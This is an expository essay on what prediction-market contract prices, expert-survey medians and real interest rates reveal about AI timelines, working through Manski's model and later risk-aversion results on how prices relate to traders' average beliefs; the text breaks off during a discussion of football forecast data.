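# What market prices and forecaster medians reveal about AI timelines

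## Prices, medians and the dates people attach to advanced AI

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. For example, someone might give the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, and some chance of never arriving. Researchers build timelines from arguments about computing power, algorithms and test results. Many other people instead take a date or probability from a market price or survey result.

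Suppose a contract paying $1 if a company reaches the milestone by a certain year sells for 20 cents, the median expert in a survey gives 2050, and long-term US government debt yields nearly 3% after expected inflation. What a reader can infer from each figure about when advanced AI will come depends on how the figure is produced and on what exactly the milestone is. This applies to the contract and the survey, which seem to answer the question directly, and to the interest rate, which seems to have nothing to do with AI.

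### AGI and transformative AI

Discussion of AI timelines centers on two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities, which match those of people across a broad range of tasks. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the course of human history, which is at least comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Neither term is exact enough to bet on, so everyone who writes a contract, survey question or economic model chooses their own test.

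The tests differ a good deal. CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a register kept by the US derivatives regulator, lists a contract called "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Under the rules on *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page run by the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, it pays if OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. OpenAI may have commercial or legal reasons to make that announcement early or to withhold it.

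The survey date of 2050 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It refers to the arrival of a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and more than half of the institute's own panel must agree that such a system exists.

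Economists tend to define their milestone by output. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, whose essay on interest rates started much of the debate about bonds and AI, use growth of 30% a year as their example of transformative AI's effect. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years; at 30% it doubles in under three. The paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) instead defines transformative AI as the ability to automate most human labour, and growth rises to 11% in its main scenario. That scenario meets the paper's definition but falls well short of 30% growth. Two sources can therefore give different dates without disagreeing, because the dates refer to different events.

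### What a binary contract is

A binary contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Exchanges commonly create them in pairs. The Yes contract pays if the event happens and the No contract pays if it does not, so a pair is worth exactly $1 whatever the outcome. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) describes how traders on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which have offered contracts on US elections since 1988, start with equal numbers of both kinds and then trade towards the one they favour.

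People trade because they disagree. Suppose a Yes contract, which pays $1 if an event happens, costs 20 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 30% likely buys it because she expects to collect 30 cents on average. Another, who thinks it is 10% likely, prefers to buy No at 80 cents because he values it at 90 cents. If people want to buy more Yes contracts at 20 cents than holders will sell, the price rises. At 25 cents, some buyers lose interest and some holders decide to sell. The price settles where the number of contracts people want to buy equals the number others will sell. This process doesn't require anyone to state a probability or compute an average.

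Reading a price as a probability starts from one trader's break-even point. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, a risk-neutral trader, who cares only about the average payoff, finds 20 cents a fair price exactly when she gives the event a 20% chance. People then treat the whole market as if it were that one trader. When a contract on George W. Bush's re-election stood at about 70% of its full payout, Marginal Revolution's *The Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) reported that most traders and researchers would call 0.7 the "market probability". Solflare does the conversion for its readers, and in the spring of 2026 its page showed AGI "before 2030" simply as 44%.

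There are also arguments that this imaginary trader is well informed. Manski found that earlier researchers relied on Friedrich Hayek's 1945 claim that a single price can serve in place of one mind holding all the information scattered among the participants, and on the idea that people who stake money have less reason to speak carelessly. Both are close to the efficient-market view that prices already reflect what traders know. Manski complained that none of these researchers had shown formally how trading produces this result, though they did have evidence to cite. When the US defence research agency DARPA cancelled a planned market meant to help predict terrorist attacks in 2003, it still maintained that futures markets often did better than expert opinion at predicting things like elections.

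### Mean, median and dispersion

A survey collects beliefs directly instead of through trading, but those beliefs still have to be summarized. An example with five invented forecasters is enough to show the effect of summarizing them.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Year by which AGI is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 2029 |
| B | 18% | 2036 |
| C | 10% | 2045 |
| D | 5% | 2060 |
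| E | 2% | never |

The mean of the five probabilities, their sum divided by five, is 20%. The median, the middle value when they are put in order, is 10%. Four of the five forecasters are below the mean because A's forecast pulls it up. If A moved to 95%, the mean would rise to 26% and the median would stay the same. Which is the better summary depends on whether A knows something the others don't or is just excitable, and the table doesn't show this.

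Dispersion is how widely the beliefs differ. Here they run from 2% to 65%, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of typical distance from the mean) of about 23 percentage points. Five people who answered 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22% would have the same mean of 20% but almost no dispersion, so someone who sees only the mean cannot tell the two groups apart.

E gives no year, so the last column has no mean. It still has a median, 2045, which is one reason surveys of arrival dates usually report medians. The Forecasting Research Institute handled "never" answers differently. It first asked its panel how likely AGI was before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming AGI does arrive by then. The 2050 figure comes only from the second question, so it is not the year by which the typical expert thinks AGI is as likely as not. That expert is also very uncertain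 about the date, giving a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. This uncertainty is separate from the disagreement between experts, and a newspaper report of "2050" tends to omit both.

### Bond yields and real interest rates

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. In the simplest kind, the borrower promises one payment, say $100 in ten years. An investor who pays $74.41 for that promise today earns 3% a year, which is the bond's yield. If the price drops to $61.39, the same promise yields 5%. Prices and yields always move in opposite directions because the future payment is fixed.

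The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation, so it reflects the return a lender expects in purchasing power. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), which are US government bonds, come close to measuring it directly because their payments rise with consumer prices. The ten-year real yield was 2.78% in October 2026, up from 2.18% in June, according to *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The thirty-year yield is slightly higher. *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) reports that the Treasury's August auction produced the highest yield for that term since October 2001. At the end of 2022, the thirty-year real rate was 1.6%.

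Such a rate might reflect beliefs about the distant future because it depends on people's decisions to save. A person who lends for thirty years gives up spending now so that she can spend in the 2050s. She has little reason to do this if she expects to be enormously richer by then, and none if she expects to be dead, unless she is saving for heirs. Chow and colleagues argue that both expectations leave fewer people willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest. Halperin, interviewed in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), compares this to the price of apples rising when fewer come to market. On this argument, the real rate would rise whether investors expected AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone, and they would reveal their expectations without being asked about AI.

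Bond yields also move for reasons that have nothing to do with beliefs about AI. The day before the August auction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the government would double its buy-backs of long-term debt, and thirty-year yields briefly fell by about 9 basis points (0.09 percentage points). *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the year's high real borrowing costs to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. When AI companies borrow to build data centres, they push yields up whether or not lenders believe in their plans.

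Analysts disagree about what caused the rise in bond yields. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reports that by one measure expectations of stronger growth were the key driver of the autumn's rise. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING ranked inflation and government deficits as the leading causes and attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-dated yields to AI, mostly through growth expectations (*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, The News International, 2026). Even if that estimate is right, AI's share could come from investors who expect modestly faster growth and have never considered growth of 30%.

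### Average belief, best forecast and truth

People who quote these numbers often don't distinguish between what the participants believe on average, the best forecast anyone could make from their combined information, and what will actually happen.

The gap between average belief and best forecast can be large even when everybody reasons perfectly. Imagine two engineers who both start by giving AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each then sees an encouraging result in her own laboratory, unknown to the other, and moves to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Each result has multiplied the odds by 27/7, a little under four. Someone who saw both results, and had reason to treat them as independent pieces of evidence, would multiply twice:

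1/9 × 27/7 × 27/7 = 81/49

Odds of 81 to 49 are a probability of 62%. This is the best forecast from the two engineers' combined information, but the mean and median of their beliefs are both 30%. If both engineers had read about the same result, 30% would have been correct. The averages are the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know how much of the participants' information overlaps.

Even the best forecast can miss the truth without anyone having made a mistake. In October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal from power by June 2003 cost 75 cents, and he fell in April 2003. That outcome fits a true chance of 55% or 95% nearly as well as it fits 75%. Many events are needed to check whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that things given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Election markets supply many events, but AGI will arrive at most once.

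A number can also match one of the three closely without matching the others. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. The survey may well have recorded the panel's beliefs accurately, but those beliefs still look too low. Conversely, if a few well-informed traders supply most of the money in a market, its price may be close to the best forecast but far from what the average trader thinks.

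Experts confuse these things too. Manski had argued that a contract's price need not match traders' average belief. The 2004 Marginal Revolution post replied that if he could show that market estimates were biased, he should be able to make steady money by trading on the bias, and his trades would then correct the price. That would be a fair challenge to someone who claimed that prices forecast badly, but Manski's argument was about beliefs. A gap between price and average belief is not enough for a trader to profit, because profit requires a gap between the price and how often the events happen.

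Manski suggested asking people directly. A market covers only those who choose to trade, whereas a survey can sample whichever population matters and show the spread of opinion as well as its centre. Surveys usually don't reward accuracy, though they can pay respondents by a scoring rule that favours accurate probabilities. The choice of population matters a great deal for AI timelines, because traders on a crypto platform, invited AI scientists and the world's bondholders are very different groups.

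The discussion begins with contract prices, explaining why a price can differ from traders' average belief, when the two stay close, and what contracts that run for years can show about AI milestones. It then covers methods for combining many forecasts into one, followed by the medians that expert panels and crowds have produced. Next are real interest rates, with the argument that links them to AI timelines, the models used to dispute it, and the behaviour of bond yields when companies release new AI models. Share prices and AI investment are the last mechanisms covered, and the conclusion considers how much can be concluded from the different numbers taken together.

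## Why a contract's price need not equal traders' average belief

Suppose the five invented forecasters, whose probabilities for AGI by the end of 2030 ran from 2% to 65%, each have $100 to trade a binary contract on that event. If each stakes everything on the side she thinks is underpriced, the price settles at 20 cents. Their mean belief is also 20%, but the price does not track the mean. If the optimist, A, drops from 65% to 21%, the mean falls to about 11% and the price stays at 20 cents. The price also stays there if she rises to 95% instead.

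In all three cases A buys Yes, and her $100 pays for 500 contracts at 20 cents. The other four think 20 cents is too much for Yes, so they put their $400 into No at 80 cents, which also comes to 500 contracts, and the market balances. The price would be the same for any belief of A's above 20%.

Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, worked out the general version of this argument in March 2004 and published a shorter account in the journal *Economics Letters* in 2006.

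### How the market clears

The model has many traders, each with her own belief, q, about the chance of the event. They are risk-neutral and take the price, p, as given because each is too small to move it. Each has a fixed sum to stake that is unrelated to her belief, so optimists are no richer than pessimists. Manski thought these assumptions might be the best case for inferring beliefs from prices.

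A trader who gives the event probability q and buys Yes at price p expects to get back q/p dollars for each dollar she spends. If q is greater than p, that is more than a dollar. Because she doesn't mind risk and her purchases don't raise the price, the last dollar looks as good to her as the first, so she stakes her whole budget. If q is less than p, the same reasoning leads her to put everything into the No contract, which costs 1 − p.

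Suppose there are 1,000 traders with $100 each. A Yes and a No together cost exactly $1, so their $100,000 pays for 100,000 of each. The Yes contracts cost 100,000 × p dollars in all. The money available to buy them is 100,000 dollars times the share of traders whose q is greater than p. The market clears when these two sums are equal:

share of traders with q > p = p

If 1,000 traders each bet $100 and the price settles at 30 cents, 300 of them must believe the event is more than 30% likely. Their $30,000 buys 100,000 Yes contracts, and the other 700 traders' $70,000 buys 100,000 No contracts at 70 cents. If 400 traders had beliefs above 30%, they would want 133,333 Yes contracts while the other 600 would want only 85,714 No contracts, so the price would have to rise. As the price rises, some Yes buyers drop out and no new ones join, so only one price can balance the market. The budgets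 don't have to be equal, as long as they are unrelated to beliefs, because 30% of a large group of traders will then hold about 30% of the money.

*Condorcet Markets* (2023) shows, in a version of the model for finite groups, that the price can fall between two neighbouring beliefs when there are only a few traders. The five forecasters' price of 20 cents is in the wide gap between B's 18% and A's 65%.

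A contract's price can differ from traders' average belief because Yes and No contracts can cost different amounts. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gives the example of a Yes contract priced at 33 cents. A trader who spends her whole budget on Yes gets twice as many contracts as one who spends the same sum on No. Each Yes contract must be matched with a No contract, so the market clears when there are two pessimists for every optimist. This puts the price at the 67th percentile of beliefs.

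In this model, most traders put an event's probability above the contract's price when the price is over 50 cents, and below it when the price is under 50 cents. When the contract on Saddam Hussein's removal cost 75 cents, the model implies that three quarters of traders thought his removal was more than 75% likely. At a price of 30 cents, 70% of traders would think the event less than 30% likely. Page and Clemen (2013) describe this as a price that lies closer to one half than the median belief does. If the median trader is right, contracts are overpriced below 50 cents and underpriced above it.

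Racetrack researchers had noticed this pattern long before. In pari-mutuel betting, the winners divide the pool of all stakes, so a horse's price is the fraction of the pool bet on it. Mukhtar Ali's 1977 article *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* derived the same clearing condition for a two-horse race in which everyone bets the same amount. Ali's large set of race results showed that favourites won more often than their prices implied and outsiders less often, and he suggested the condition as an explanation. If 80% of the money is on the favourite, then in the model 80% of bettors think its chance is better than 80%. If the typical bettor is right, such favourites will win more than 80% of their races. Manski, who had reached the equation independently, credited Ali with it in both versions of the paper.

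### How far the mean can be from the price

A price of 30 cents determines only the share of traders whose beliefs are above 30% and the share whose beliefs are below it. The mean belief consistent with a price p is highest when the share p who buy Yes are certain of the event and the remaining 1 − p have beliefs just below the price. It is lowest when the buyers' beliefs are just above the price and everyone else considers the event impossible.

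highest mean: p × 1 + (1 − p) × p = 2p − p²

lowest mean: p × p + (1 − p) × 0 = p²

The mean belief can approach these limits but not reach them, and a mixture of the two extreme populations can produce any value in between. The price is always halfway between the limits. At a price of 0.30, the mean belief can be anywhere between 0.09 and 0.51, and at 0.05 it can be anywhere between 0.0025 and 0.0975.

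The range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%, and it shrinks towards either end. Manski concluded that prices near zero or one are very informative about the mean, which is true in percentage points. For rare events, however, the ratio between the highest and lowest possible means often matters more. At 5 cents, the mean could be anywhere from one chance in 400 to about one in ten, a 39-fold difference, compared with less than sixfold at 30 cents. A government could respond differently to an event depending on which of those two probabilities was closer to traders' average belief.

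These extremes are unlikely, but much milder differences between traders are enough to make the price differ from their mean belief. Here are three invented populations of 1,000 traders with equal budgets.

| Population | 300 traders believe | 700 traders believe | Mean belief | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dismissive | 35% | 2% | 11.9% | 30 cents |
| Mostly open to it | 90% | 25% | 44.5% | 30 cents |
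| Nearly agreed | 31% | 29% | 29.6% | 30 cents |

The average trader in the second population thinks the event is almost four times as likely as the average trader in the first does. The price is 30 cents in both because 300 traders value the contract above that and 700 value it below. Eric Rasmusen (2004), an economist, made the same point on his blog, writing that markets of this kind work on "inequalities, not equalities". His example was a contract on George W. Bush's re-election that was trading at 70. That price would hold if 30% of traders gave Bush no chance and the rest gave him 70.001%, for a mean of 49%. It would also hold if 30% gave him 69.99% and the rest were certain he would win, for a mean of 91%.

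The first and third populations also show that the price does not indicate how widely traders' beliefs vary. Traders in the third barely disagree, while in the first a minority takes the event seriously and the majority has dismissed it. If 300 traders were almost certain of the event and 700 thought it almost impossible, the price would still be 30 cents, although no trader would believe the probability was close to 30%.

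If traders' budgets are related to their beliefs, the price can be even further from their average belief. The market then clears when the share of money on Yes, rather than the share of traders, equals the price. Suppose ten rich traders own 30% of the money and think the event 60% likely, while 990 others think it 5% likely. The price is 30 cents. The mean belief weighted by money is 21.5%, within the bounds of 9% and 51%, but the mean across traders is under 6%. Applying the bounds to traders requires knowing something about who holds the money.

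### Traders who learn from the price

Traders might reasonably revise their beliefs when they see the price. Manski allows for this by letting each trader replace her original belief with a weighted average of that belief and the price. In the second population, traders who give the two equal weight move from 90% to 60% and from 25% to 27.5%, and the mean falls from 44.5% to about 37%. But everyone's belief is still on the same side of the 30-cent price. Risk-neutral traders stake everything however far their beliefs are from the price, so they place the same bets and the price doesn't change. The argument fails only if seeing the price moves some traders' beliefs to the other side of it. Manski said that nobody knew how traders use prices to revise their beliefs.

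Traders who average their beliefs with the price learn only a limited amount from it. In the earlier example, two engineers were each at 30%, although their combined evidence justified 62%. A market of such traders, all at 30%, would stay at 30 cents if they averaged their beliefs with the price. To reach 62 cents, each would have to infer from the other's willingness to pay that she had seen good news too. Economists have proved that a price can reflect all private information in this way, and Manski lists what one such proof, published by Grossman in 1976, required. Traders had to begin with the same view of the world, receive private signals of a known form, update by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities), and know that everyone else was doing the same. Manski assumed none of this, so he was not surprised that his market was inefficient.

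Other economists and bloggers thought his assumptions about traders were unrealistic. Daniel Davies (2004), in *What do IEM prices actually mean?*, objected to the assumption that they are price-takers, able to buy any amount at the current price. On the Iowa market, each offer is for a limited number of contracts, and a buyer takes the cheapest first. Suppose sellers offer 100 contracts at 50 cents, 50 at 51 and more at 52 and above. Someone with $500 who thinks the contract is worth 52 cents buys the first 150 and stops, with most of her money unspent. Someone who thinks it is worth far more keeps buying. With accounts of the same size, traders who think the contract is far underpriced therefore stake more than those who think it is slightly underpriced. Davies guessed that this made prices somewhat better than the model implied. A commenter answered that the 52-cent buyer could leave a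 bid in place and wait for sellers, which would weaken the effect but not necessarily remove it.

The bounds depend on the price alone, so they are just as wide when everyone has $100. Davies also thought they were wide because some accounts were much bigger than others, but another commenter pointed out the mistake.

The strongest objection concerns risk. In a comment on Rasmusen's post, James Shearer wrote that almost nobody would put their entire wealth into Bush contracts at 70 cents because they thought his chance was 70.001%. If people instead bet in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, he argued, the price becomes an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. Manski acknowledged a similar point in the 2006 version, noting that other economists had shown that one form of risk aversion makes the price equal the budget-weighted mean belief. Other forms give other relationships.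 He concluded that, in general, a price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. A reader therefore can't work out traders' beliefs from the price alone.

### Whether average belief was the claim

Manski complained that researchers were "uncomfortably vague" about why a price should be read as a probability, although some of them had called the price of the Saddam contract the probability of war. By 2006 he had softened the phrase to "imprecise", but he still objected to treating market efficiency as a general truth when it was "only a hypothesis that may hold in some settings".

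In a 2004 Marginal Revolution post, *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, the economist Alex Tabarrok called Manski's paper "something of a red herring". He granted that the price is not the mean belief of the participants and asked, "But who said it was?" Supporters of prediction markets, he argued, claim that the price is a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best. He added that Manski had neither challenged this claim nor shown that any other way of combining people's information predicts better.

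He was right about some of the supporters. A few months earlier, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, had said that an efficient market's price would be the best predictor of the event. They described the price as "the market's expectation", but warned that the market's median expectation is not the same as the participants' median expectation. Their evidence was also about accuracy. In the week before each of the four US presidential elections from 1988 to 2000, the Iowa market's forecasts of the parties' vote shares were off by about 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.1 for the final Gallup polls. But those forecasts came from contracts that pay in proportion to a candidate's vote, so their accuracy does little to show whether a price of 70 cents on a win-or-lose contract means a 70% chance of winning.

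Two years later, Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote that academic and popular discussion had treated prices as interchangeable with "the market's beliefs", and they set out to show that prices are usually close to traders' mean belief. Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, called Manski's result "puzzling" because these markets frequently predict very well. Manski's result is puzzling for that reason only if one expects the mean belief to predict well too.

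Evidence from today's much larger markets suggests that a well-informed minority, not the average trader, makes prices accurate. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, reports a study of 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of accounts made persistent profits, and their trades did most to move prices towards the eventual outcome. The majority did most of the trading but did not make prices more accurate, and the winners' profits came from their losses. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of trades on the US exchange Kalshi during the 2024 presidential election, found that an unrepresentative set of traders had not distorted the price. The study covers only one election, and Kalshi's price closely followed those on other exchanges,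 so some of its accuracy may have come from them.

These findings support Tabarrok's defence of prices as forecasts, but they make it harder to treat prices as opinion polls. If 3% of accounts are responsible for most of a market's accuracy, its price is a poor guide to what the other 97% think. A commenter on Davies's post raised this problem in 2004. James Surowiecki, author of *The Wisdom of Crowds*, had suggested that market prices were probably close to the average belief, and the commenter asked why anyone should then bother with a market when they could simply ask people.

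Reports about AI often make the claim that Tabarrok disowned. The Information, a technology news site, suggested that bets on AI might offer clues to what people who follow the field expect, and reported that traders on Manifold, where people bet play money, "think it's a coin flip" whether AGI will come before or after 2036. In Manski's model, a price of 50 cents is as consistent with a mean belief of 25% as with one of 75%. The 44% that Solflare displayed for AGI "before 2030" is consistent with a mean anywhere from 19% to 69%, and this mean is weighted by dollars staked, so it may be far from the mean over traders. Actual ranges are probably narrower, since real traders hold some of their money back. But under either Manski's account or Tabarrok's, the price doesn't reveal how many people expect AGI by 2030 or how strongly they disagree. It can still be used to forecast whether AGI will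 come by 2030, provided that there is reason to think markets forecast this sort of event well.

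## When the price does stay close to the average belief

In Manski's market, a trader who thinks a contract is worth one cent more than its price stakes everything she has on it, so a price of 30 cents is consistent with any mean belief between 9% and 51%. Most people would risk very little for an expected gain of one cent and much more for a gain of forty. In their 2006 reply, Wolfers and Zitzewitz therefore let each trader choose how much to stake, and found that the price then equals the average belief in one case and stays close to it in many others.

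### The case where they are equal

Suppose traders have log utility, meaning they value money by its logarithm. A trader like this minds losing half her wealth as much as she would enjoy doubling it, so she never stakes everything on an uncertain event.

She has wealth w, gives the event probability q, and buys x Yes contracts at price p. If the event happens she ends up with w + x(1 − p), and otherwise with w − xp. She chooses x to maximize

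q × log(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) × log(w − xp)

At the best x, buying slightly more would neither help nor hurt her on balance, which gives

q(1 − p) / (w + x(1 − p)) = (1 − q)p / (w − xp)

Multiplying out and solving for x gives her demand:

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

If x is negative, she sells Yes, which is the same as buying No. At a price of 30 cents, a trader with $100 who thinks the event is 31% likely buys about five contracts for $1.43, and one who thinks it is 50% likely buys about 95 for $28.57. In Manski's model, both would buy about 333.

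Every contract bought is a contract sold, so the demands of all traders must add up to zero. The term p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and drops out:

sum of w(q − p) = 0, so p = (sum of wq) / (sum of w)

The price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price equals the unweighted average.

The five invented forecasters, with $100 each, would again produce a price of 20 cents. But the price would now rise to 26 cents if A moved from 65% to 95%, and fall to 11 cents if she dropped to 21%. In Manski's market it stayed at 20 cents both times. The three populations of 1,000 traders that all produced a price of 30 cents would now produce prices of 11.9, 44.5 and 29.6 cents, which are their mean beliefs.

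Unequal wealth quickly separates the price from the average belief. If A has $500 and the other four still have $100 each, the price is 40 cents, although the five forecasters' mean belief is 20%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz thought weighting beliefs by wealth might improve the forecast, since people with a record of good judgment may have grown richer. Even if it does, the weighting makes the price a worse guide to what the typical trader thinks.

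### Other attitudes to risk

Log utility belongs to a family of preferences indexed by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. A risk-neutral trader has γ = 0, a trader with log utility has γ = 1, and higher values mean more caution. The table shows what the price would be at four values of γ in markets where all traders have equal wealth, half hold one belief and half hold another.

| Half believe | Half believe | Mean belief | γ = 0 | γ = ½ | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
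|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 30% | 35.0¢ | 30.2¢ | 30.0¢ | 29.9¢ |
| 10% | 50% | 30% | 50.0¢ | 34.1¢ | 30.0¢ | 27.6¢ |
| 5% | 15% | 10% | 15.0¢ | 11.1¢ | 10.0¢ | 9.4¢ |
| 1% | 19% | 10% | 19.0¢ | 13.3¢ | 10.0¢ | 7.4¢ |

Bolder traders (γ < 1) pull the price towards 50 cents because Yes and No contracts cost different amounts, as in Manski's market. More cautious traders (γ > 1) push it away from 50 cents. Very cautious traders respond strongly only when the price is far from what they believe, so those who are nearly certain have the most influence. When the event is unlikely, most of those traders are nearly certain that it won't happen.

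An approximation in the work of He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, leads to a rule of thumb for the size of the gap. If m is the mean belief and σ the standard deviation of beliefs, then for beliefs that are spread evenly around the mean and not too widely,

price − m ≈ (1/γ − 1) × σ² × (1 − 2m) / (2m(1 − m))

Doubling the dispersion of beliefs roughly quadruples the gap between the price and the average belief. For a given dispersion, the gap is much larger when the average belief is 5% or 10% than when it is 40%, and it disappears at 50%.

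Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the gap between the price and the average belief for traders with several kinds of preference. When beliefs ranged evenly over 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average, except with risk-neutral traders. Doubling the range widened the gap, but it stayed small at ordinary levels of caution. They concluded that the case Manski described, which he had thought might be the best one, was the worst. They acknowledged that their results were less reassuring for prices near zero or one and for traders split into two distant camps, as in the second and fourth rows of the table.

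Gjerstad had reached the log-utility result separately in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*. He also proved that if beliefs are symmetric around their mean, the price lies between the mean and 50 cents when γ is at most zero or between ½ and 1, and lies farther from 50 cents than the mean is when γ is above 1. His calculations suggested that the price also lies between the mean and 50 cents when γ is between zero and ½, but he could not prove it.

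Gjerstad then asked how large the gap would be for realistic traders. He took 0.5 to 1.5 as the usual range of estimates for γ and drew beliefs from Beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Some of his curves were almost flat, some were humps and some were lopsided, and several spread beliefs over 60 percentage points or more. With γ between 0.68 and 0.97, the range estimated in a well-known 1982 study, the price was within 0.8 cents of the mean belief for the hump-shaped curves and closer still for the lopsided ones. But all the mean beliefs he tested were between 30% and 70%, where the gap is smallest, so his figures don't show how well the result holds for an event that most traders consider unlikely.

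### Traders who differ in more than their beliefs

He and Treich showed that, among traders who share the same preferences and wealth and don't revise their beliefs, log utility is the only utility function that makes the price equal the mean belief for every possible spread of beliefs. They also found that prices lean towards 50 cents for all symmetric beliefs exactly when traders' absolute prudence (−u‴/u″, where u is the utility function) is more than twice their absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′). In the family above, this condition is the same as γ below 1.

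When beliefs are lopsided, even the direction of the gap between the price and the average belief can change. If γ is ½ and three quarters of traders believe 10% while the rest believe 90%, the mean is 30%. Going by the symmetric case, the price should be above 30 cents, but it is 27.2 cents.

Differences in caution matter more. He and Treich consider two traders, one who puts the probability at 10% and one who puts it at 90%, so their mean belief is 50%. Both have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning their caution doesn't depend on their wealth. If the optimist is three times as risk-averse as the pessimist, the price is 25 cents. If the pessimist is three times as risk-averse as the optimist, the price is 75 cents, even though their beliefs are the same.

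The price also moves when traders have something at stake outside the market. People who would be richer if the event happened sell Yes to insure themselves against its not happening. Suppose traders with log utility have a mean belief of 20%, and each would gain half her current wealth if the event occurred. The formula in He and Treich then gives a price of 14.3 cents. A market on AGI could well attract such traders, for example people who own shares in AI companies. Traders who feared losing their jobs to AGI would push the price the other way.

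The price can also depend on how many outcomes the market has contracts for. Suppose a market sells three contracts, one for AGI arriving before 2030, one for the 2030s, and one for later or never. Two equally cautious traders agree that the first outcome has a 40% chance. One gives the other two outcomes 10% and 50%, and the other gives them 50% and 10%. If both traders have constant absolute risk aversion, the pre-2030 contract costs 47 cents. If the market sold only Yes and No contracts on AGI before 2030, the Yes contract would cost 40 cents. With log utility, the price would be 40 cents in both markets.

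### Why prices move too little on news

Beliefs stay fixed in all these models. In *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) studied how the price responds to public news that everybody interprets in the same way. They found that the price moves less than it should when traders start with different beliefs and their bets are limited by wealth. The limit can be a fixed budget, as in Manski's model, or a tendency to take fewer risks as one gets poorer, as with log utility.

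The mechanism is easiest to see when traders have fixed budgets. Good news raises the price of Yes and lowers the price of No, so optimists can buy fewer contracts and pessimists can buy more. For the market to balance, some people who would have bought No must buy Yes instead. The trader who is now indifferent between the two sides therefore started with a lower belief than the trader who would have been indifferent without the news. This makes the price rise less than it otherwise would.

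Suppose traders' beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the price starts at 50 cents. Then news arrives that is nine times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. An observer who started at 50% should move to 90%. If traders are risk-neutral and have fixed budgets, the price rises to only 75 cents. With log utility it rises to 81.6 cents, which is the traders' new mean belief. The mean moves less than the observer's belief because the news barely changes the beliefs of traders who were already nearly certain. With constant absolute risk aversion, the price rises to 90 cents.

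So a price can equal the mean belief and still underreact to news. In this example, the price that reacts fully is further from the mean. Ottaviani and Sørensen also showed that underreaction grows as beliefs spread out and disappears if everyone starts with the same belief. They expected underreaction to create the favourite–longshot bias, the racetrack pattern in which favourites are underpriced and outsiders are overpriced. Unlike Ali's explanation, theirs doesn't require the typical bettor to be right.

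### Beliefs measured alongside prices

Testing whether a price matches the average belief requires measuring beliefs, which few researchers have done. Wolfers and Zitzewitz collected three pieces of evidence. The first is from the eve of the 2004 US election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents on the exchange Tradesports and polls found that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Assuming that traders resembled the public, Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated which distributions of belief would fit both numbers. The mean belief was between 54% and 59% under every attitude to risk they assumed, including Manski's. This is weak evidence that prices stay close to the average belief, because prices near 50 cents are close to the mean in most models.

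Wolfers and Zitzewitz's richest data came from Probability Football, a free contest in which players gave the probability that a team would win each National Football League game. A player earned 100 points for complete confidence in the winner, earned none for saying 50%, and lost 300 for complete confidence in the loser. Under this scoring, honest answers earned the most points on average. The data included about 1.4 million forecasts over four seasons. Wolfers and Zitzewitz dropped the two fifths of players who often answered 0% or 100%, apparently to gamble on a prize.

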